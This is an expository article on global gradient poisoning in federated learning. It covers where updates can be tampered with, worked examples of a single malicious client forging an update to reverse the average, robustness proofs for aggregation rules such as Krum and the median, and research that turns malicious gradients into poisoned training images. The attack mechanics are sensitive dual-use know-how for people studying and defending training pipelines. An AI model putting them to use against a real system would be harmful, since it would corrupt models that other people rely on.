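# Global gradient poisoning in federated learning

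## What happens in a training round and where its gradient can be altered

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. In their design, each participating device (a client) uses its own data to compute an improvement to a shared model, and a central server combines these improvements without receiving the data. Google has used the method for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, Gboard, and Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri. Other groups have built versions in which the clients are hospitals or banks.

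The server cannot inspect the clients' data or watch their training, so it has to judge each client by the list of numbers it sends. The clients have to trust the server to combine those lists correctly. In global gradient poisoning, an attacker corrupts the combined gradient that a training round applies to the shared model, either by sending false contributions or by altering a sum after the contributions have been added.

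### From broadcast to new model

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a round into five steps. The server selects some clients; with phones, it typically considers only those that are idle, charging and on an unmetered connection. It sends them the current model. Each selected client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, a vector with one entry for each model parameter. The server combines the updates into a single vector, the aggregate, usually by averaging. It then applies the aggregate to the shared model, and the next round starts from the result. Training on phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds per model, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each round. When the clients are organisations, there are usually 2 to 100, and most take part in every round.

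In the simplest version of the averaging step, each client sends a gradient: the direction in which the model's error on that client's data rises fastest. The server moves the model the opposite way. With every client taking part, McMahan and colleagues write this as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

where $w_t$ is the model at round $t$, $g_k$ is the gradient from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client holds, $n$ is the total over all clients, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The weighted sum is the aggregate.

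Sending a gradient after every small step costs a lot of communication. Federated Averaging, the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed and that most later work builds on, therefore lets each client take many local steps before it reports, and the server averages the resulting models. Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, showed that this comes to almost the same thing as the formula above. Let $\Delta_k$ be the difference between client $k$'s model after local training and the model it received, and let $\Delta$ be the average of these differences. Then

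$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \Delta$$

which is one step of gradient descent with learning rate 1 and with $-\Delta$ in the gradient's place. They named $-\Delta$ the pseudo-gradient. As *FDA-Opt* (2025) explains the prefix, the vector did not come from differentiating a loss function, but the server can treat it as if it had.

The term "pseudo-gradient" has since been used more loosely, for one client's model change as well as the average of all of them. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, uses "(pseudo) gradient" for what a single client submits. In both senses, a pseudo-gradient is the ordinary product of several steps of training, and "pseudo" does not imply deceit. A forged gradient is a vector that an attacker makes up to pass for a pseudo-gradient, without honest training.

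When the server treats the averaged update as a gradient, a poisoned average can affect later rounds as well as its own. *FDA-Opt* calls the averaged update trustworthy because it draws on many clients, and for that reason lets the server carry statistics about it from round to round. The adaptive methods of Reddi and colleagues do this with a running average, $m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\Delta_t$. If $\beta$ is 0.9, a corrupted aggregate enters the running average with weight 0.1, which falls to 0.09 one round later and 0.081 the round after that.

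In a small example, ten clients with equal weights train a model with a single parameter. Each honest client sends the value 1, meaning "raise the parameter by 1". When all ten are honest, the aggregate is 1, and the server adds it to the parameter. Equal weights are a common simplification, which Zhang and colleagues also use in their benchmark. Under the original weighting, a client's influence grows with $n_k$, which the server cannot check against the data. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, list clients that train on a small dataset but claim it is large, in this case to collect rewards.

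Many systems filter updates before averaging them, removing, shrinking or down-weighting suspicious ones. In *EnCAgg* (2026), for example, the server compares the other clients' gradients with those of a few clients known to be honest, and averages the ones that pass. Robust aggregation rules, such as taking the median instead of the mean, filter and combine updates in one operation.

### Five places to tamper

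An attacker can interfere at five points between a client's data and the new model. The table shows each one in the ten-client federation, where a filter inspects updates individually.

| Point of attack | What happens to the numbers | What the filter sees | Aggregate applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Corrupted examples lead client 10's normal training to −1 | Nine updates of 1, one of −1 | 0.8 |
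| Finished update | Client 10 computes 1 and sends −1 | Nine updates of 1, one of −1 | 0.8 |
| Channel | Client 10 sends 1, and −1 arrives | Nine updates of 1, one of −1 | 0.8 |
| Partial sum | Two machines add up five clients each; one reports −5 instead of 5 | Ten honest updates if it runs before the adding; only 5 and −5 if it runs after | 0 |
| Aggregate after filtering | The server computes 1 and applies −1 | Ten honest updates | −1 |

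The filter cannot tell the top three rows apart because it receives only the vectors, not what caused them. They differ in what the attacker can achieve. With data poisoning, the client follows the training procedure on corrupted examples, for instance images with swapped labels. As *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) points out, the server knows nothing about the private data, so a malicious client can change it at will. But the attacker can send only what training on some dataset would produce. An attacker who overwrites the finished update can send any vector.

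Some defences work at this point without looking at the vector. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system of the time, which used Android's remote attestation to check that an update came from a genuine device running the genuine app. This gives some protection against compromised phones but none against a farm of unmodified phones on which people type misleading text, a case that Bonawitz and colleagues leave open.

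An attacker on the channel between client and server can alter an update without controlling the client. *SecureDrive-FL* (2026), a system for monitoring drivers, distinguishes a passive eavesdropper, who stores the traffic, from an active one, who replaces updates on their way to the server. In their surveys, Avent and colleagues count replacement as one way of poisoning an update, whereas Raj P V and colleagues put channel attacks in a separate category. The filter works the same way wherever the update was altered, but the difference matters to an operator acting on the filter's result, because excluding client 10 would punish the victim if its update was replaced in transit. Google's system encrypts all its network traffic, which makes both eavesdropping and replacement much harder.

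Servers compute partial sums because one machine cannot easily handle thousands of large updates. In the design of Bonawitz and colleagues, a Master Aggregator distributes work to several Aggregators and combines their results. *Project Florida* (2023) has the same two stages, and *Totoro+* (2026) describes centralised or hierarchical designs as common in the frameworks of Meta, LinkedIn, Google, IBM and Apple. A filter at the top of such a hierarchy can check only sums, while one lower down can check individual updates but runs on the machine that may be compromised. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum to the server, also prevents the filter from checking individual updates, even when every machine is honest.

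Filters on individual updates run before aggregation, so they can't catch a change to the final aggregate. The resulting model has to be tested instead. In *SecureDrive-FL*, the server measures the new model's error on a small set of clean examples each round. If the error is more than three standard deviations from its running mean, the server discards the round and keeps the previous model. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) also proposes a way to restore the model after the server detects an attack, so that honest clients don't have to start again. This kind of test can catch sudden damage, but it will probably miss a slow drift or a change that doesn't affect performance on clean examples. It also doesn't protect against a dishonest server, which can attack without altering the numbers. According to *DIST-FL* (2026), an attacker at the server can manipulate which clients take part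 or replay an aggregation, even when protected hardware adds the updates.

Where a gradient can be altered depends on the system's architecture, which Google, one of the largest users of federated learning, recently changed for Gboard. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe the new production system, in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of gradients. Training runs on the server side in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that run only code whose identity outsiders can verify. A client therefore has no update to falsify, though it can presumably still upload false examples. Machines still exchange partial results, but over encrypted links and only after the main machine has checked the identity of the software on the others. Whether this is still federated learning depends on the definition.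 Avent and colleagues' 2019 definition requires raw data to stay with the client, but Google's team adopted a broader one in 2024.

### What the name covers

"Global gradient poisoning" is not an established term. *How to Defend Against Large-scale Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) calls the server's average the global gradient, but classifies the attack on it as model poisoning. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) uses a closer term, "poisoned aggregated gradient", for what its attacker produces by changing one client's vector. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) borrows "Byzantine" from distributed computing, where it describes a component that may output anything.

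The meaning of "model poisoning" has also shifted. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) used the term for attacks that make the model misclassify a few chosen inputs, and contrasted these with research on Byzantine attacks. Zhang and colleagues use it mainly for attacks that stop the model from learning at all, which is close to the opposite. A result about "model poisoning" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's goal.

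Taken literally, "global gradient poisoning" covers both false updates aimed at the aggregate and direct changes to a partial or final sum. The literature mostly treats these separately. Avent and colleagues note that whoever compromises the aggregator can easily do any kind of damage to the model. They don't consider this case further, because cryptographic proofs of correct computation could expose such an aggregator, and research on those proofs is much the same for an ordinary data centre. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses*, place possible attackers at the client, at the server and in the channel, and call the client the most common case. The survey by Raj P V and colleagues is slightly inconsistent. It lists attacks on the aggregation mechanism among the things a server can do, but its overview of attack types assigns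 attacks on model performance to participants only. As a result, most measurements of how well a filter works assume an honest server and don't apply to the bottom row of the table.

The most detailed published classification of model poisoning, by Zhang and colleagues, rests on the same assumption. In *training-time* attacks, the malicious client changes how it trains, for example by altering the loss function or the number of passes over the data. These attacks are often combined with data poisoning. In *post-training* attacks, the client trains normally and then tampers with the result, for example by adding random noise or flipping signs, knowing only its own update. *Update-time* attacks happen as clients submit their updates, when the attacker can eavesdrop on honest updates or coordinate several clients, and can shape a false update to resemble the honest ones. Despite the name "update-time",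 all three kinds happen on the client's side before any filter runs, and none alters a sum of updates.

### What the attacker wants, knows and controls

An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy in general, while a backdoor makes the model misbehave only on chosen inputs. Avent and colleagues give the example of a model that labels green cars as birds. Some versions require the attacker to add a small visual mark to the picture, and others work on any green car. Avent and colleagues also warn that the two goals can overlap, since an attack on a feature that occurs in every test example is in effect untargeted. The ten-client federation can illustrate only the untargeted kind, because its model has a single parameter. The attacker can push that parameter too far, not far enough or the wrong way, but a backdoor needs many parameters, so that some can change while overall behaviour stays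 the same.

Researchers usually assume the attacker knows the current model, because the server broadcasts it to every participant. They differ on whether the attacker also sees the current round's honest updates. Zhang and colleagues call an attacker who sees them "omniscient". Such access is a strong assumption when traffic is encrypted, but in one attack they describe, the colluding clients instead estimate the direction of honest training from the models they had before tampering. Some attacks also require the attacker to know the filter or guess at one.

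An attacker's control depends on its share of the clients and how often those clients take part. One client in ten contributes 10 per cent of the average. One phone among 5,000 contributes 0.02 per cent, and in a population of hundreds of millions the server may never select it again. Organisations that train together take part in every round, so a malicious one can watch how the model responds and adapt. The attackers in *EnCAgg* do this while sharing gradients with one another, and each decides every round whether to poison or to send a genuine gradient to build trust.

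## Proofs about what a tampered gradient can do to an average

A client's share of the average limits its influence only if its update is about as large as everyone else's, and plain averaging doesn't limit the size of updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, proved that a single Byzantine client can set the average to any vector it chooses. Later proofs mostly concern how many bad clients replacements for the average can withstand, and how much error those clients can still cause.

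### One client against an average

The theorem covers every rule that multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero weight and adds up the results. Let the updates be $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and the weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, and suppose client $n$ wants the aggregate to equal some vector $u$. It sends

$$g_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(u - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i g_i\Big)$$

When the server multiplies this by $\lambda_n$ and adds the other terms, the honest contributions cancel and $u$ remains. That is the whole proof.

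In the ten-client federation every weight is 0.1, and the nine honest clients together contribute 0.9. To turn the aggregate from 1 to −1, client 10 has to contribute −1.9, so it sends −19. A client with a smaller weight can do the same by sending a larger negative number. One phone among 5,000 would have to send −9,999.

To set the average exactly, the attacker needs to know the sum of the other updates, and the full version of the proof in Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues' preprint *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) assumes it does. An attacker that has to guess the sum is less precise. If the honest updates add up to 10 instead of 9, sending −19 produces an average of −0.9 instead of −1. A client that only wants to wreck the model can send an enormous vector without knowing the other updates. The server could cancel the attack by giving client 10 a weight of zero, but it would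 first have to find out which client is malicious.

### Four replacements for the average

The average is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the updates, and squaring gives a distant update a lot of influence. Blanchard and colleagues showed that replacing the average with the submitted update that has the smallest sum of squared distances to the others stops one attacker but not two. Suppose eight honest clients send 1, client 9 sends −17 and client 10 sends −1. The average of all ten is −1, which matches client 10's update. Client 10's sum of squared distances is 288, against 328 for an honest client, so the server applies −1.

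Their own rule, Krum, leaves distant updates out of each candidate's score. To guard against $f$ bad clients, the server adds up each update's squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and applies the update with the lowest total. With $f=2$ in the example, each honest update scores 0 and client 10's scores 24, so the server applies the honest value, 1.

Krum can still pick an attacker's update, but only one that lies fairly close to the honest ones. To be picked, a bad update must score no higher than any honest update. An honest update has $f+1$ non-neighbours, at least one of which must be honest, so all its neighbours, including any bad ones, are at least as close to it as that honest non-neighbour. The proof can therefore bound the chosen update's distance from the true gradient using only distances between honest updates. The proof requires $n > 2f+2$, so with ten clients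 at most three can be bad. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) raised the limit to any $f$ below $n/2$ by counting one more neighbour.

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each model parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) introduced both to this setting in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. The median takes the middle value for each parameter, or the midpoint of the middle two. The trimmed mean discards the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values and averages the rest.

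The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to the updates. With one parameter it is the same as the ordinary median, but with several it can differ a lot from the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each parameter separately. If three clients each raise a different one of three parameters by 1, the coordinate-wise median is zero for all three, while the geometric median raises each by a third. This difference matters in federated learning because honest clients may well have data about different things.

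When nine clients send 1 and client 10 sends −19, all four rules return 1. But this test is too easy, because the honest clients agree perfectly. Suppose instead that they send 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.4, which still averages 1. The plain average of all ten updates is still −1. The median, the geometric median and the trimmed mean with $f=1$ return 0.95, and the 2022 version of Krum returns 1.0. The attacker shifts the results of three of the four rules by 0.05, compared with 2 for the plain average.

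### How much error a robust rule allows

The current definition of robustness compares a rule's error with the disagreement among honest clients. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced the first version. The stricter one below is the version that Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, use to compare Byzantine clients with data poisoning. Take any set $S$ of $n-f$ clients, and let $\bar g_S$ be the average of their updates and $\Sigma_S$ the covariance matrix. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for all possible updates and every such set,

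$$\|F(g_1,\dots,g_n) - \bar g_S\|^2 \le \kappa\, \lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_S)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$, the largest eigenvalue, is the variance of the updates along the direction in which the clients disagree most. The squared error can be at most $\kappa$ times that variance, so a smaller $\kappa$ means a better guarantee. The condition has to hold for every set $S$ because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. The plain average doesn't satisfy the condition for any finite $\kappa$.

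No rule can meet this definition if half the clients may be bad. Suppose five clients send 1, five send −1, and $f=5$. Either group could be the honest one. The values within each group are identical, so the variance is zero and the definition allows no error. The rule would therefore have to return both 1 and −1.

The same kind of argument shows that some error is unavoidable even when most clients are honest. Allouah and colleagues proved that

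$$\kappa \ge \frac{f}{n-2f}$$

Their proof also applies to the ten-client federation. Suppose eight clients send 1 and two send −1, with $f=2$. If the eight are the honest clients, their variance is zero, so the rule must return exactly 1. But if the two who sent −1 are honest and two of the eight are bad, the honest clients sent six 1s and two −1s, with an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75. The rule still returns 1, so its squared error is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. That is a third of the variance, so $\kappa$ is at least 1/3.

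With four bad clients, the result is much worse. If six clients send 1 and four send −1, the rule must again return 1. But the honest clients may be two who sent 1 and all four who sent −1. Their average is −1/3, their variance is 8/9, and the squared error is 16/9, so $\kappa$ is at least 2. Here the rule raises a parameter that the honest average would lower. The attackers sent 1, as two honest clients did, so no filter could have told them apart by their updates.

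The plain average would have done less damage in this case, since it gives 0.2. A robust rule can discard honest gradients even when nobody attacks. If all ten clients are honest and two send −1, a rule that guards against two attackers has to ignore those two clients.

The proofs also give upper limits on $\kappa$ for particular rules. The one for the geometric median is short. Let $m$ be the honest average, $x$ the geometric median, and $r$ the distance between them. Going from $m$ to $x$ brings each bad update closer by at most $r$. Each honest update $g_i$ gets farther away by at least $r - 2\|g_i - m\|$. Since $x$ has the smallest total distance to all the updates, the total can't have increased, which gives

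$$(n-2f)\, r \le 2 \sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \|g_i - m\|$$

The bad updates no longer appear in the bound, so it holds however extreme they are. With two bad clients in ten, the error is at most 2.7 times the average distance of an honest update from the mean of the honest updates. With four, it is at most 6 times that distance.

The table gives the upper limits for ten clients. The figures for the trimmed mean and the two medians come from formulas by Allouah and colleagues. Those for Krum and MultiKrum come from Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. MultiKrum averages several of the updates with the best Krum scores (here $n-f$ of them).

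| Rule | κ with two bad clients in ten | κ with four bad clients in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible (lower bound) | 0.33 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | at most 2.7 | at most 36 |
| MultiKrum | at most 4.4 | at most 17.3 |
| Median and geometric median | at most 7.1 | at most 36 |
| Krum | at most 7.8 | at most 17.5 |

These limits don't show which rule is best, because the true values may be much lower. For 100 clients with ten bad ones, the formulas of Bareilles and colleagues put Krum's $\kappa$ between 1.2 and 6.6 and MultiKrum's between 0.5 and 2.6. The ranges overlap, so they don't prove that MultiKrum is better, although practitioners clearly prefer it. The exact values for the median, trimmed mean and geometric median are still unknown.

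Bareilles and colleagues present their result as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, but it is the first only for this way of measuring error. In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues had already proved a weaker guarantee for a nearly identical rule, limiting its error to a multiple of the largest distance between two honest updates.

### Disagreement between honest clients

Honest clients in federated learning disagree because their data differ, and the permitted error grows with that disagreement. In the ten-client federation, suppose the honest average is 1 and $\kappa$ is 1/3, the best possible value for two bad clients. The guarantee then rules out an aggregate with the wrong sign only if the honest standard deviation is below about 1.7. With the table's limit for Krum, the standard deviation must be below about 0.36.

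Allouah and colleagues worked out what this means for the finished model. They assumed that clients compute exact gradients on all their data, and that the total variance of the honest gradients never exceeds some number $G^2$. After $T$ rounds with a suitable learning rate,

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\hat\theta)\|^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*)}{T}$$

The left side is the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient at the final model, which would be zero if training had fully converged. On the right, $\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)$ is the honest clients' average loss at the start, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest it can get, and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. Only the second term shrinks as training goes on. If all honest clients have the same data, $G$ is zero and an attacker can only slow training down. Otherwise some error can remain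 however long training lasts, and no algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant times $(f/n)\,G^2$.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, found that bad clients still affect the final error even when the server removes every malicious gradient. Their goal is a model that works for all $n$ clients, but when the server excludes some clients, the model cannot learn from their data. Allouah and colleagues avoid this by aiming only for a model that suits the honest clients.

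Allouah and colleagues also proposed a remedy, nearest neighbour mixing. Before applying the robust rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself. This reduces the variance among honest updates and gives a new coefficient of at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$. With 1,000 clients, ten of them bad, the bound on Krum's coefficient falls from about 6 to about 0.6. With ten clients, two of them bad, however, the formula gives $2(\kappa+1)$, which is worse than the original $\kappa$.

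Mixing nevertheless works better in small groups than the formula suggests. Allouah and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 17 clients whose data differed sharply, four of them malicious. Without attackers, the model reached 98 per cent accuracy. Under the worst of five attacks, Krum alone reached 10 per cent, no better than guessing, and Krum with mixing reached 70 per cent. Yet with 17 clients and four attackers, adding mixing raises the proven limit on $\kappa$, so a worst-case limit is a poor guide to which rule will work best against a particular attack.

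### Small errors in many parameters

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) describes another weakness, which the one-parameter example does not show. If honest updates typically differ from their average by $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters, then by Pythagoras' theorem the distance between an honest update and the average is about $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, or $1000\sigma$ in a model with a million parameters.

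Krum scores an update only by its total distance from other updates. An update that matches the honest average in every parameter but one, and is off by hundreds of $\sigma$ in that one, can score as well as an honest update. A forged update can also differ slightly in many parameters at once, as in *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019).

The original guarantee for Krum reflects this problem. Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's output points, on average, in roughly the right direction if

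$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|g\|$$

where $g$ is the true gradient and $\eta$ depends only on the numbers of clients. For ten clients with two bad ones, their formula gives $\eta = 6$. The true gradient must therefore be more than six times as long as the typical error in an honest update. That becomes harder to satisfy as training nears its end and the gradient shrinks. Clients can reduce $\sigma$ by computing each gradient on more examples, but halving it takes four times as many.

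El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that even where the condition holds, convergence does not guarantee a useful model. A neural network's training can settle at many points, some of them useless, and an attacker with enough leeway can steer the model towards a bad one.

Coordinate-wise rules prevent an attacker from putting the whole error into one parameter, because they compare each value with the other clients' values for the same parameter. They still allow a small error in every parameter. An error of $0.1\sigma$ in each of a million parameters produces a Euclidean distance of $100\sigma$.

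El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan, a defence that selects a set of updates with a rule such as Krum and then applies a form of trimmed mean to each parameter. It requires $n \ge 4f+3$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ the number of bad ones, so a ten-client federation could tolerate only one.

The permitted error also depends on which variance the definition of robustness uses. The original version, which the limits in the table use, adds up the variances of all the parameters. If each parameter has variance $\sigma^2$, the total is $d\sigma^2$, and the permitted error grows with $\sqrt{d}$. The stricter version uses only the largest variance in any direction, which is $\sigma^2$ regardless of the number of parameters if the honest clients disagree equally in all directions. A rule with coefficient $\kappa$ under the original definition may have a coefficient up to $d$ times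 as large under the stricter definition.

Some rules meet the stricter standard but require a lot of computation. SMEA, which Boudou and colleagues analyse, checks every group of $n-f$ clients and averages the one whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. There are 45 groups to check for ten clients with two bad ones, but about $5 \times 10^{20}$ for 100 clients with 20 bad ones, which is too many for any server to check directly.

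In some systems, clients send only the sign of each gradient entry and the server takes a majority vote. Sending only the sign turns −19 into −1, which nine honest clients outvote. But *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) lists very large models and data that differs between clients as unsolved limitations of the method, and of robust distributed learning in general.

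### What the proofs take for granted

All these guarantees assume that the server is honest. Blanchard and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote and suggest running copies of the server on several machines so that no single machine has to be trusted.

The server must also see each update separately, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, though they note that the updates can be anonymous. Secure aggregation hides individual updates and gives the server only their sum, which is the kind of linear rule that one client can control.

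Krum and the trimmed mean require the server to set $f$, the number of bad clients, and a wrong value can cause a large error. If two clients send −19 and the server has set $f = 1$, the trimmed mean discards one −19 and one honest 1, and returns −1.5. The two medians don't use $f$ as a setting, but their guarantees still depend on it.

When the server selects different phones each round, $f$ also varies by chance. Suppose one phone in ten is bad, and the server draws 50 at random and plans for up to ten bad ones. It will draw more than ten bad phones in about one round in a hundred, or around five times in a 500-round training run.

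The requirement that fewer than half the clients are bad applies only when the server has only the clients' updates. If it also has clean data, or knows that certain clients are honest, it can tell which of two equally large groups to trust. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023) proposes a method for any number of attackers.

Blanchard and colleagues also assume that honest updates are independent samples from a single distribution, which is rarely true when clients hold different data. The $(f,\kappa)$ definition does not require that assumption, but it applies to each round separately, whereas rules with memory can also use a client's past behaviour.

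## Proofs and tests that compare gradient tampering with data poisoning

The guarantees for Krum, the trimmed mean and the medians hold even against clients that can send any update. Many real attackers may be able to corrupt only their training data, and an operator who expects nothing worse may doubt that such a strong defence is worth its drawbacks. Some proofs show that data poisoning does as much harm as gradient tampering, while others show that gradient tampering does more. The results differ mainly because the proofs measure different kinds of harm.

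### What a data poisoner cannot do

A data poisoner can send only gradients that some dataset would produce, and it must choose that dataset before training starts. A Byzantine client has neither restriction, so it can respond each round to what it has seen. It can also imitate any data poisoner, which makes it at least as powerful.

How much the first restriction matters depends on the loss. Suppose the model has a single parameter $\theta$ and the loss on an example $z$ is $z\theta$, where $z$ must lie between −1 and 1. The gradient is then $z$, so client 10 could not send the −19 that reversed the ten-client average, whatever dataset it used. With the squared loss $(\theta - x)^2/2$, the gradient is $\theta - x$, so client 10 could send any value by choosing an extreme enough $x$.

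Under the second restriction, the poisoner's gradients still change during training, because the same data give different gradients as the model changes. But the poisoner cannot observe the other clients' updates and respond to them.

### When data can reach the same model as gradients

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* proves that, under certain conditions, neither restriction limits where an attacker can steer the shared model. The theorem concerns personalised federated learning, in which each client $n$ keeps its own local model $\theta_n$ alongside the shared model $\rho$. Training minimises

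$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \sum_n \|\rho - \theta_n\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_n$ is the loss on client $n$'s data $D_n$, and the second term is a penalty that keeps the local models close to the shared one. Each client reports the gradient of its own penalty with respect to $\rho$, which is $2\lambda(\rho - \theta_n)$, and the server adds these up.

The theorem requires convex losses, a constant learning rate and an attack whose gradients converge to a fixed vector. It also requires that a client supplying enough honest data gets a local model arbitrarily close to the one that generated its labels, whatever data the other clients supply. Linear and logistic regression both meet this last condition. Under these conditions, a client can move the shared model to a given target with a converging gradient attack if and only if, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the client could bring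 the shared model within $\varepsilon$ of that target by supplying some dataset.

The proof uses an intermediate attack, in which the client fixes a false local model and otherwise follows the procedure. Suppose nine clients have so much data that their local models stay at 1, and client 10 wants the shared model to be −1. At −1, the nine honest gradients add up to $-36\lambda$, so a gradient attacker's gradient must converge to $+36\lambda$ to hold the model there. Client 10 can produce that gradient without making it up by fixing its local model at −19. It can also obtain that local model from data by labelling many examples as a model with parameter −19 would, since the recovery guarantee ensures that training finds a value close to −19. Conversely, any dataset produces a local model, which then produces a sequence of gradients.

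The theorem shows that the two attacks can achieve the same results, though those results may be limited. If the penalty is $\lambda\|\rho - \theta_n\|$, without the square, a correctly computed gradient is never longer than $\lambda$, so the server can discard any that is longer. Nine clients that pull towards 1 will then outweigh the tenth, whichever attack it uses. The researchers tested a gradient attack on a model that reads handwritten digits, with one attacker against ten honest clients holding 6,000 images each. The attacker tried to make the model read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. The attack succeeded with the squared penalty but failed with the unsquared one.

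Even when an equivalent dataset exists, it may be easy to spot. In linear regression with the squared penalty, an attacker can reach any target with a single false example. But the example's input has to grow in proportion to the number of clients and its label with the square of that number, so a basic check for outliers could catch it. Examples of ordinary size can have the same effect, but the number needed grows with the square of the number of clients.

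The equivalence also means that known limits on Byzantine defences apply to defences against data poisoning. If two of ten clients are poisoners, no algorithm can guarantee that the distance between the shared model and the average of the honest clients' preferred models will be less than a quarter of the largest distance between any two of those preferred models. If half the clients are poisoners, no algorithm can guarantee any bound of this kind.

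Deep neural networks do not meet the recovery guarantee. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the network's function, so no dataset can distinguish the two versions. The theorem covers the last layer of a network if the other layers stay fixed and the attacker can find inputs that those layers turn into the vectors it needs. It does not cover an attacker whose gradients do not converge. Boudou and colleagues also object that the theorem applies only to plain averaging, which has no guarantees against bad clients. That objection is fair for Krum and the trimmed mean, although the unsquared penalty limits each client's influence, much as the geometric median does.

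### Rebuilding data from a malicious gradient

Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether data poisoning can match gradient attacks on neural networks. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) adapted gradient inversion from privacy research, where an attacker intercepts a client's gradient and searches for the training images that would have produced it. Bouaziz and colleagues instead started from a malicious gradient and searched for images and labels whose gradient was as close to it as possible.

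In the privacy attack, some images always match the gradient, because real images produced it, but a malicious gradient may not match any image. Each image in these experiments has 3,072 numbers, while the network has 1.6 million parameters, so one image can produce only a small fraction of the gradients an attacker might want.

The task was to sort small colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, so random guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy. Bouaziz and colleagues imitated three malicious gradients. The first was meant to reverse training and the second to stall it. The third came from *A Little Is Enough*, the attack that shifts many parameters slightly. In the tests with plain averaging and ordinary stochastic gradient descent, poisoned images made up 1 per cent of each training batch. Images built from the third gradient made training diverge in three of four runs, which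 left the model no better than random guessing. Images built from the other two at most slowed training.

MultiKrum did not reliably stop the third kind either. When it was set to tolerate 10 per cent bad inputs and only 5 per cent of all inputs were poisoned, it accepted 91 per cent of the poisoned images, and the model's accuracy fell sharply. It accepted almost none of the images meant to reverse training.

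The attacker in these experiments knew the model's current weights, the training algorithm and the aggregation rule, and had a sample of data from the same distribution as the training set. It also made new images for every training step, so only the first of the two restrictions on data poisoners applied. A malicious client in federated learning could do something similar, since it receives the model every round and can change its data freely, whereas someone who plants false examples in a public dataset can choose them only once. The attack weakened when Bouaziz and colleagues required each poisoned image to stay close to a real one, and stopping training early limited the damage.

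### Equal guarantees for training

In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) asked whether defending against Byzantine clients is excessive if the real threat is data poisoning. They compared the lowest error any algorithm can guarantee against data poisoners with the error a particular algorithm achieves against Byzantine clients.

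Their argument for the first part is the one that limits the robustness coefficient $\kappa$, with datasets in place of updates: the server cannot tell whether a minority with unusual data is honest or poisoned. The bad clients need only follow the training procedure on their chosen data, so the limit applies to data poisoners too. The remaining error is at least of order

$$\frac{f}{n} \cdot \frac{G^2}{\mu}$$

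where $f$ of the $n$ clients are bad and $G^2$ limits the variance among honest clients' gradients. The constant $\mu$ comes from an assumption called the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, under which the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. Strongly convex losses satisfy it, and so do some others.

For the second part, each client sends a running average of its gradients and the server applies the trimmed mean. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that the guarantee on this algorithm's final error grows with $f$, $n$ and $G$ at the same rate even when the bad clients are Byzantine, meaning they can send anything.

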